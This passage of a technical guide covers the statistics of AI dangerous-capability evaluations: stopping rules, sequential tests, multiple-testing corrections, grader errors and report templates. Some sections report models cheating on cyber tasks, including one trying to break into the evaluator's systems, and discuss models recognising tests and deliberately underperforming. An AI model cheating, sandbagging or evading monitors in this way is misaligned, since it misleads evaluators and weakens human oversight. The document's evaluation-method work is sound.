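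The 7.2% error rate applies even when the first 29 trials all fail and the evaluator stops there, because it depends on what the evaluator would have done after a success. An outsider can't tell that from the results, so a written plan is the only good evidence of it.

Repeating a failed test raises the chance of a false pass more. A model with a 10% success rate has a 4.7% chance of passing each 29-trial test, so it has a 21% chance of passing at least one of five and a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten. If the first test had three successes and the second had none, the second alone gives an upper bound just under 10%, but all 58 trials together give 12.8%. A developer can also repeat a test without intending to cheat, by retraining a model that failed and testing the new version when the retraining hasn't changed its success rate.

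*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) measures the effect of this practice on AI agents' poker results, adjusted so that the true difference was zero. Stopping at the first favourable check produced a false claim in 61% of 2,000 simulated entries, with a median stopping time of 59 hands.

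### Stopping once the model can't pass

Stopping early doesn't change the error rate if the remaining trials can't change the decision. If a plan allows at most 11 successes in 179 trials, the evaluator can stop at the twelfth, because no later result could clear the model. A model with a 30% success rate reaches its twelfth success after 40 trials on average, 139 fewer than the full test.

The usual exact bounds remain valid after such a stop. The lower bound is unchanged because the twelfth success arrives by trial 40 if and only if there are at least 12 successes in 40 trials. The usual upper bound is slightly too high, so it is conservative. Failing to clear the model still doesn't show that it has crossed the trigger. For example, if a plan allows two successes and the third comes on trial 12, the 95% lower bound is only 7%.

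### Planning more than one look

An evaluator who wants the option of extending a test can divide the 5% error between the planned looks before testing starts. With two looks at 2.5% each, the model clears after 36 trials with no success, or after 54 with at most one. The total error can't exceed 5%, because the chance of passing at least one of the two tests is at most the sum of the chances of passing each.

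That sum counts some results twice, since a model with no success in 54 trials has already cleared at 36. An exact calculation allows the second look to come at 48 trials:

0.9³⁶ + (36 · 0.1 · 0.9³⁵) · 0.9¹² = 2.3% + 2.5% = 4.8%.

So the option to extend requires seven more trials at the first look and two more at the second than the invalid rule used. The first look can stay at trial 29, but that uses nearly all of the 5%, so the second look can't come until trial 67.

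Medical trials have long used planned looks at the data, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI benchmarks. It uses Pocock's method, which holds every look to the same stricter standard. One of its stopping rules ends testing once a score is confidently above or below a threshold. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once the interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points cut the cost by 80%. The paper relies on a normal approximation and adds examples in batches of 100, so the exact sum above is better suited to a few dozen trials with hardly any successes.

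### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's test, from the 1940s, lets the evaluator check after every trial. For a 10% trigger it works as follows.

1. Before the first trial, choose a success rate that a harmless model might have, here 1%.
2. Start with a score of 1. After each failure, multiply it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After each success, multiply it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.
3. Clear the model if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted error of 5%.
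4. Give up if the score falls to 0.2 or below.

The score is how many times more likely the results are under a 1% success rate than under a 10% rate. Thirty-two straight failures raise it to 21, which clears the model. A success in the first eight trials ends the test without clearing the model, while a single later success delays clearance to trial 57.

The score can also be read as a gambler's money. If the true rate is 10%, each trial multiplies the score by 0.9 · 1.1 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 1 on average, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If the true rate is above 10%, the bets are unfavourable and the chance is smaller.

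The table compares the rules. The averages assume that the evaluator stops as soon as the model can no longer clear.

| Rule | Clears a 10% model | Clears a 5% model | Clears a 1% model | Average trials, 1% model | Most trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 trials, no success | 4.7% | 23% | 75% | 25 | 29 |
| 46 trials, at most one success | 4.8% | 32% | 92% | 45 | 46 |
| Unplanned extension from 29 to 46 | 7.2% | 37% | 93% | 32 | 46 |
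| Planned looks at 36 and 48 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% | 38 | 48 |
| Wald's test | 4.2% | 30% | 89% | 35 | no limit |

Compared with the fixed 46-trial plan, Wald's test saves about ten trials on a 1% model but has three percentage points less power. The saving can be larger when the two rates are closer together. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, gives the example of checking that a pass rate has not dropped from 90% to 80%. A fixed plan takes 109 trials, while Wald's test takes about 52 on average if the rate is still 90%. These savings mostly disappear if the evaluator runs all the trials in parallel.

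Many descriptions use a slightly lower clearing threshold, (1 − β)/α, where α is the permitted error and β is the chance of failing to clear a harmless model. With α at 5% and β at 10%, that gives 18, the figure in *ConSol* (2025). Wald's formula is an approximation, but a threshold of 20 guarantees the 5% limit however the evaluator decides when to give up. They can ignore the threshold for giving up, stop when the money runs out, or resume a month later. A second evaluator can take over the score and continue multiplying, provided the task and the model are the same. Ordinary p-values don't allow this because the product of two p-values is not a valid p-value, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out.

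The evaluator must choose the 1% before seeing the data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 10,000 tests that stopped when a score of this kind reached 20. The tests wrongly rejected the true rate 4.2% of the time when the alternative rate was fixed in advance, and 22.5% of the time when the score used the rate that best fitted the data so far. A poor choice made in advance only reduces the test's power. The score tuned to 1% tends to fall when the true rate is 5%, while with a score tuned to 5%, it takes 56 straight failures to clear a model.

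The test remains valid without complete independence, as long as each trial of a model at or above the trigger has at least a 10% chance of success given all earlier trials. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which uses the betting version to certify that agents are reliable enough, gives an example in which every outcome copies the first and the error rate is 50% instead of 5%. If a provider caches the first response and replays it, Wald's test will clear a model with a 10% success rate 90% of the time.

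### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Wald's test gives a decision about one trigger, while a *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every trial. With 95% probability, all of those intervals contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop for any reason and report the latest one.

A simple version for success counts keeps every rate p for which the observed number of successes has a probability above 0.05/(n + 1), where n is the number of trials so far. After 29 trials that all fail, the upper end is 19.8%, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary two-sided interval. The upper end falls below 10% after 69 trials with no success, or 94 with one. A fixed plan with a one-sided bound needs 29 or 46, so being free to stop at any point requires 40 to 48 more trials. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that the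 intervals can be kept to less than twice the width of fixed-sample ones, but that extra width matters when the interval has to fit below a low trigger.

Recent work on AI evaluation tries to reduce the number of questions needed by using older models' results to choose which ones to ask. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. The intervals remain valid even if the predictions from older models are wrong. On some data sets, however, choosing questions at random did better than the more elaborate rules. Careful selection helps even less with a suite of a dozen tasks, since the evaluator will want to run them all.

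For a planned test against a known trigger, two looks at the data are usually enough and are easy to explain to a reviewer. A confidence sequence makes more sense when the length of testing isn't known in advance, for example when an evaluator adds runs whenever computing time is available.

### Does a Bayesian need any of this?

AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops sampling early, once a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width (Pilditch 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine validation settings, most with 200 items run ten times each, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and barely changed the scores. Hariri and colleagues also propose adding trials until a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. Pilditch defends the approach with the stopping rule principle, the principle that Bayesian conclusions depend on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant.

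That is correct, but it doesn't limit how often a model at the trigger threshold is wrongly cleared. Suppose a developer starts with a uniform prior and clears a model as soon as the probability that its success rate is below 10% reaches 95%. The model clears after 28 trials with no success, 45 with one, 60 with two or 75 with three. If the developer is willing to run up to 75 trials, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% will clear in 11% of tests. The Bayesian probability is right on average over models whose rates follow the prior, and Ramdas and colleagues accept that peeking does no harm when the prior expresses what the statistician believed beforehand. But they warn about default priors, which most evaluators use.

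Stopping on width is especially weak when successes are rare, because an interval narrows fastest after an unbroken run of failures. Pilditch recognises this, so optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Pilditch also reports a simulation in which nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The tool looks useful for cutting the cost of large benchmarks, but it wasn't built to guarantee a 5% error at a trigger and shouldn't be used for that.

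### Several tasks, prompts or checkpoints

Evaluators often test a model with several prompts, *scaffolds* (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) or *checkpoints* (versions of the model saved during training). Whether they need to correct for the number of tests depends on what they claim.

Suppose the claim is that every version is below the trigger, and the evaluator makes it only if each version passes its own 95% test. No correction is necessary, and the proof is short:

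- If the claim is false, at least one version is at or above the trigger.
- The evaluator makes the claim only if that version passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The FDA, the US drug regulator, treats trials the same way when a drug has to succeed on each of several main outcomes. Requiring every version to clear reduces the test's power. With the 46-trial plan, a version with a 1% success rate clears 92% of the time, but five such versions all clear only 67% of the time if their results are independent. Using 61 trials for each version, with two successes allowed, raises that 67% to 89%.

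The claim that at least one task is above the trigger does need a correction. With ten trials per task and a trigger of 30%, six successes put the 95% lower bound above the trigger. If all 12 tasks in a suite have a true rate of exactly 30%, at least one will reach six successes 44% of the time. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by 12, which raises the cut-off to eight successes. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

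This correction makes a real danger easier to miss. If the model has a 60% success rate on one task, it reaches six successes 63% of the time but eight only 17% of the time. A developer could present the stricter rule as good statistical practice while using it to dismiss warnings. When missing a dangerous capability is worse than a false alarm, it is better to keep the threshold at six and run fresh trials on any task that reaches it.

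Intervals that must all hold at once also need to be wider. If a model fails all ten trials on each of 12 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for any one task chosen in advance is 26%. For all 12 bounds to be correct at once with 95% confidence, Bonferroni's correction raises each to 42%. This correction can be needlessly strict when the estimates share the same items, and Arawjo's evalstats package accounts for that when widening its intervals for comparisons between models. Checking results repeatedly makes the problem worse. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated 40 cases exactly at a threshold. Uncorrected intervals wrongly excluded the threshold for at least one case 19% of the time with one check and 76% of the time with 20.

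### Reporting only the configuration that stood out

Testing five checkpoints and reporting only the one with the fewest successes has the same flaw as repeating a test until it passes. If all five have a true success rate of 10%, there is a 21% chance that at least one will have no successes in 29 trials.

Reporting only the highest score fails in the other direction. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, ten times each, and the true success rate is 20% with every prompt. The best prompt will have about four successes on average, twice the true rate. In 28% of such searches it will have five or more, and its 95% lower bound will then be above 20%. (The highest of the ten upper bounds needs no correction, just as with the tasks in a suite.)

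Searching for the best prompt is still good practice, since an attacker will do the same. The solution is to choose the configuration using one set of trials and calculate the bound from new ones. *ProxyGuard* (2026) tested this in a simulation of methods for releasing data, where the analyst picked the most promising of 20 candidates. Tests wrongly validated the chosen candidate 43% of the time when they reused the data it was picked on, and 3% of the time when they used data kept sealed until then. New trials of the same tasks are enough for a claim about those tasks. If someone tuned the prompt to the suite and the claim covers other tasks, the evaluator needs new tasks too.

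Another option is to keep the original data and correct for the number of checkpoints tested. A developer who wants to release whichever of five checkpoints clears can test each at 99% confidence. Each checkpoint then needs 44 straight failures to clear instead of 29, and the chance of wrongly clearing any of them stays within 5%.

### Errors over a series of releases

Limiting the chance of error to 5% for each release doesn't limit it to 5% across many releases. If a developer tests ten successive models whose true success rates are all exactly at a 10% trigger, using a new 29-trial test each time, the chance that at least one will clear is 38%. The expected number of wrong clearances is the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the tests are related, so 20 such models would produce about one on average.

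Those figures are a worst case, because a model well above the trigger is much easier to detect. A model with a 20% success rate has only a 0.15% chance of failing all 29 trials. The errors come mainly from models near the trigger, and a developer whose models improve gradually may release several such models before one is clearly above it.

The number of candidates tested matters more than the number released. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) describes a hypothetical training run with 500 checkpoints, 490 of them unfit for release. Each of 12 tests wrongly passes an unfit checkpoint 30% of the time, and a checkpoint has to pass all 12. Even with this requirement, each of the 490 unfit checkpoints has its own chance of getting through. The expected number that do is 0.4 if the tests' errors are mildly correlated (0.2 on Pollanen's scale) and 4.3 if the correlation is 0.4.

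A developer can set an error budget for the whole series of releases. Allowing 2.5% for the first release and halving the allowance for each later one keeps the total below 5%, however many releases follow. With a 10% trigger, the first model needs 36 straight failures, the second 42 and the tenth 95, because each halving adds about seven trials. At $85 a run, the tenth test would cost about $8,000, which few developers would find a serious obstacle. But the longer tests would also keep more harmless models from being cleared, unless the plans allowed for some successes.

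## Check the assumptions and report the result

An exact bound accounts only for chance variation in how many trials succeed. The evaluator has to check the bound's assumptions separately.

| Assumption | How to check it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The grader recognises every success | Give it correct solutions written in different ways | Regrade by hand, or divide the bound by the grader's sensitivity |
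| Every run gave a valid result | Count crashes, refusals and interrupted runs | Count them as successes when computing an upper bound |
| Trials are independent | Look for cached answers, leftover files and shared faults | Reset the environment and repeat the affected runs |
| Test conditions match the claim | Compare budget, tools, prompts and model version | Retest, or narrow the claim |
| The model tries to succeed | Compare its results on similar harmless tasks | Look for evidence that doesn't depend on its effort |
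| The evaluator followed a fixed plan | Compare the dated plan with the run logs | Start again with new trials |
| The tasks represent the threat | Ask outside specialists what is missing | Limit the claim to the suite |

### Grading errors

Suppose a grader passes a share s of real successes (its *sensitivity*) and rejects a share c of real failures (its *specificity*). If the true success rate is p, the observed rate will be

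q = s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

If the grader misses a fifth of real successes and never passes a failure, an upper bound of 10% on the observed success rate becomes an upper bound of 10%/0.8, or 12.5%, on the true rate.

False passes lower the corrected figure. With a specificity of 95%, the same 10% would become 6.7%. A developer trying to clear a model shouldn't apply that reduction without strong evidence, because overestimating the false passes makes the bound too low. Assuming no false passes is the safe choice because it gives the highest bound. For a lower bound, false passes are the main danger, because at a specificity of 95%, a model that never succeeds will still get about five passes in 100 trials.

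Sensitivity is hard to measure when the model fails every trial, because there are no real successes to show the grader. The evaluator can test the grader on prepared solutions instead. If it accepts 20 out of 20, its sensitivity is above 83% with 97.5% confidence. After 29 failures in 29 trials, the 97.5% upper bound on the observed success rate is 11.9%. Dividing this by the lower bound on sensitivity gives an upper bound of 14.4% on the true rate, with at least 95% confidence. With a perfect grader the bound would be 9.8%, so uncertainty about the grader is enough to prevent the evaluator from showing that the true rate is below a 10% trigger. The calculation also assumes that the model's successes would look like the prepared ones. A grader may accept every reference solution and still reject a correct answer that is rounded differently, as in the CORE-Bench case.

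The alternative is to regrade the failures by hand, preferably all of them. Suppose a suite produces 120 failures, and a person checks 30 at random and finds no missed successes. The other 90 could still include as many as nine. Nine successes would raise the pooled bound from 2.5% to 12.7%, before allowing for the 5% risk of error in the check.

### AI judges

A simple program can't check the answers to some tasks, such as planning a laboratory procedure, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. Arawjo simulated what happens when researchers run statistical tests directly on a judge's scores. One pass/fail judge agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is conventionally called "almost perfect" on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The tests still found a difference between two equally good conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the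 intended 5%.

An automated judge that usually agrees with human graders can still bias a comparison, because its remaining errors may all favour one side. In Arawjo's constructed example, the judge was biased towards long answers, and its scores showed no benefit from a change that made a system's writing plainer and shorter. A correction based on 15 human-graded answers per version put the version with shorter answers ahead by 1.4 points out of 25.

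The correction is called prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the items, and researchers use the average gap between the human and judge scores to adjust the judge's average over all the items. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition, with a minimum of 15, and says researchers should apply the correction however closely the judge seems to agree with the human graders.

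This works less well for a small capability suite. Arawjo's evalstats package requires at least 50 items for the correction and can't yet combine it with repeated runs. Rare successes are a more serious problem. If the true rate is 3%, a random sample of 30 trials has a 40% chance of containing no successes. The people and the judge may then agree on every item, and the correction will treat the judge as perfect even though it hasn't been tested on a success. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements, one in each direction. Having the judge grade some known successes would be more informative.

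### Crashed, refused and interrupted runs

Suppose a developer uses the 30-trial plan, which allows up to two successes for a 20% trigger. The model succeeds once and fails 26 times, and the other three runs end in a crash, a refusal and a provider timeout.

| Treatment of the three runs | Count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1 of 30 | 15% |
| Dropped | 1 of 27 | 16% |
| Successes | 4 of 30 | 28% |

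The model passes under the first two treatments but not the third. Only the 28% bound is valid whatever caused the problem. The complete data could have contained at most four successes, and the exact bound rises with the number of successes, so the bound for four successes is at least as high as the bound from the complete data.

As with the interrupted GPT-6 Astra run, dropping a run is reasonable only if the fault is unrelated to how the run was going. A crash of the target server may be related, because a nearly successful exploit can cause one. The evaluator should define what counts as a fault before the first trial and check successes and failures alike, because investigating only surprising successes removes false passes but leaves false failures in.

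A refusal counts as a failure if the claim is about the released model and a user who gives up when refused. It is not evidence about what the model could do for someone who can get around the refusal. If a model refuses five of ten attempts and fails the other five, the upper bound on its capability is at best 45%, based on five trials, rather than the 26% that would come from counting all ten. Testing a version with the safeguards switched off avoids most of this problem. Reaching the token limit counts as a failure if that limit is part of the claim, but a provider's timeout is missing data.

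### Successes by cheating

Cheating can change a result far more than a few crashes can. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. On one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside server to try to get into AISI's own systems. Asking the models afterwards was little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated them. It also warns that its automated monitor can miss cases.

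METR (2026), an independent evaluator, showed how much the treatment of cheating can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task that the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person needs to do the task.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
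| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR counts cheating as failure in its standard method, but it considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

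If the model cheats on a run, the evaluator can't tell from that run whether it could have solved the task properly. Counting the run as a failure is cautious when claiming that the model has reached some level of ability, but not when claiming that it falls short of one. For an upper bound, the evaluator should count the run as a success, or close the loophole and repeat the whole task.

### The conditions of the test

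The bound applies only to the settings the evaluator used, including the token limit. On the cyber ranges, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected further gains beyond it. Evaluators can check whether the limit is holding a model back by plotting progress against tokens used. If progress levels off well before the limit, a higher limit probably won't help much. If progress is still rising at the limit, the evaluator needs to allow longer runs or narrow the claim.

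The cyber ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. A bound on the success rate at 100 million tokens may therefore be too high for an attack on a well-defended company. It may also be too low if the attacker has a larger budget and the company is poorly defended.

An agent's tools can change between tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute used to give agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. After some agents took action against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened that access before resuming. If a newer model scores lower under the tighter rules, the rules may be the reason. Rerunning an older model under the new rules would help separate the effect of the rules from that of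 the model, though with ten trials each, only a large change would show.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran limited tests on the final version. It argued from broader capability tests that the two versions didn't differ materially. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the bound then depends on a judgement that the versions are similar, and a handful of repeat trials on the final version can't replace that judgement.

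*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that even the same version of a model may have different capabilities depending on the provider, for example because one provider stores its parameters at lower precision. Evaluators can check for this by first running a few items with published scores and investigating any large gap from those scores.

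The same guidance recommends choosing prompts and settings on separate data. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. For a suite of 12 tasks, that leaves about three for the final result, and if the model failed all three, the bound for tasks outside the suite would be 63%. For a small suite, it is better to tune on practice tasks from elsewhere. The separation also matters less for an upper bound, because tuning a prompt to the test tasks tends to raise the score, whereas too little tuning is more dangerous because it can make the bound too low.

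### When the model suspects a test

If a model recognises a test and deliberately fails a share d of the trials it would otherwise have passed, the observed rate is p(1 − d), where p is the true success rate. An insensitive grader has the same effect. If the model fails half of those trials, a 10% upper bound becomes 20%. If it fails all of them, the trials provide no upper bound.

Nobody has a good general estimate of d. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the behaviour changed, or by how much.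 Without a direction and a size, the 43% can't be turned into a correction. The audits also tested behaviour, so d could be zero in a capability test of the same model.

Reading transcripts helps only if a model's suspicion that it is being tested appears in them, and the International Network cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests found a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Monitors typically review an agent's actions and written reasoning, so a clean transcript may become weaker evidence of honest effort.

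Evaluators can compare a model's results on the dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks that need the same skills. A model that always repairs a certain kind of software flaw but never manages to exploit it deserves a closer look. The comparison won't catch a model that hides the skill on both kinds of task.

### What a safety margin can cover

Some of these gaps will remain after every practical check. Google therefore adds a safety margin when it decides whether a model may have reached a critical level. The margin allows for uncertainties that include the limits of its threat modelling and evaluations. In its description, Google gives reasons for the margin but not its size. This caution affected its assessment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and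 concluded only after later analysis that it had not.

If the trigger is a number, the margin can be one too. For example, with a 20% trigger, a developer could clear a model only if its upper bound is below 10%, which protects against any combination of gaps that at most doubles the success rate. A grader that misses a fifth of successes makes the true rate 1.25 times the observed rate. If a larger budget would raise the rate by another quarter, the combined factor is 1.56, which the margin covers. If the model also gives up 30% of the successes it could have had, the factor rises to 2.2, which exceeds the margin. Multiplying the rate also can't correct for tasks that were impossible to solve.

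The factor of two is a judgement about how wrong the test could be. The 95% doesn't cover this error, because repeating the test can't show what would happen with an untried budget. Raising the confidence level doesn't account for it either, because the margin this adds shrinks with more trials while the uncertainty about the untried budget stays the same. Going from 95% to 99% raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.2% after 30 failures, but only from 0.10% to 0.15% after 3,000.

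An evaluator could ask experts for a probability distribution for each multiplier and combine these distributions with the data. This would at least expose the assumptions to criticism, but the resulting percentage would be a degree of belief and would no longer limit the share of unsafe models that the developer clears.

Adding a margin also requires more trials. For a model with a true rate of 5%, lowering the limit from 20% to 10% raises the number of trials from 30 to 179 at the same 80% power, and the cost from $2,550 to about $15,200. Fixing the grader or paying for a few longer runs is often cheaper than adding a margin to cover uncertainty about them.

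### A report for an invented suite

In this example, the policy trigger is an average success rate of 20% over a suite of 12 cyber tasks, and the developer has decided in advance to require a bound below 10%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Average success rate over these 12 tasks, equally weighted |
| Trials | 15 per task, 180 in total |
| Successes per task | Task 1: 4; task 2: 2; task 3: 1; tasks 4 to 12: none |
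| Invalid runs | 3 server crashes (1 on task 2, 2 on task 4), counted as successes |
| Method | Exact binomial bound, trials pooled across tasks |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 9.2% (10 of 180) |
| Other treatments of the crashes | 7.2% as failures, 7.3% if dropped |
| Highest rate on any one task | Below 51% (task 1) |
| Tasks outside the suite | No claim; first trials alone give a bound of 34% (1 of 12) |
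| Stopping rule | Run all 180 trials, or stop at the twelfth success, counting crashes; plan dated before the first trial |
| Grading | Exact match to a hidden flag; reference solutions passed on all 12 tasks; a person checked every run |
| Model | Final release version on the developer's own servers, safeguards off |
| Conditions | 50 million tokens per run, command line, no internet; prompt chosen on four practice tasks |
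| Signs of test awareness | Model mentioned a possible test in 31 runs (2 successes); 5 successes in the other 149 |
| Safety margin | Factor of two, for larger budgets and internet access; not part of the 95% |

The suite average meets the developer's limit even when every crash counts as a success. But the model succeeded on 4 of 15 attempts at task 1, and its true success rate on that task could be as high as 51%. If that task alone could cause the harm, 9.2% is the wrong number to quote. Readers can see this only because the report gives the counts for each task.

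The entry on test awareness is weak evidence. The model did no worse in the runs where its output mentioned a test, but seven successes are too few for a useful comparison, and test awareness may have gone unmentioned in other runs.

### What guidance asks for

Official guidance covers much of this template but usually doesn't specify the statistical method. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The draft's practices are voluntary, and one of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for evaluators to report confidence intervals and reduce errors by AI judges, but such calls often don't recommend methods.

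The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Canada, the EU, the UK and the US, published guidance in July 2026. It asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It recommends using a power analysis to choose the number of items, and describes agreeing on the experiments before starting them (preregistration) as best practice. A dated plan with a stopping rule fits this advice.

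The guidance accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals as measures of uncertainty, as long as they are "appropriate". An evaluator who saw 100 failures and no successes could report a standard error of zero and claim to have followed it. The template prevents this by naming the exact method and the direction of the bound. The guidance is mainly for automated question-and-answer tests, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. It does not cover how to interpret results.

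According to the International Network's summary, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A bound by itself would meet none of these requirements. The entries on grading and invalid runs bear on internal validity, which means that the result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test. The entries on conditions and outside tasks address external validity, which is about whether the result carries over to real conditions. The other details help someone else reproduce the test.

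### What reports usually contain

Arawjo cites a review of over 400 published benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Many tools for small evaluations show no uncertainty either, including an earlier one of Arawjo's. LLM Comparator displays 95% intervals, but with no description of how it computes them.

Unlabeled error bars can mislead more than a bare count, which at least lets readers compute the right interval themselves. For 3 successes in 10 trials, bars of one standard error run from 16% to 44%, while the two-sided exact 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the trigger is 50%, a reader who mistakes the shorter bars for a 95% interval will think the test has ruled out a 50% success rate.

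AISI clearly labels the shaded bands on its chart of progress on The Last Ones as the range from the worst run to the best, and the caption gives the number of runs for each model. Such a band isn't a confidence interval, and its width depends on the number of runs. If runs are independent and ties are rare, the next run has an 18% chance of falling outside the range of the previous ten, and a 33% chance of falling outside the range of the previous five. Several models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that point, which AISI marks with a dashed line, so their bands may narrow there simply because there are fewer runs.
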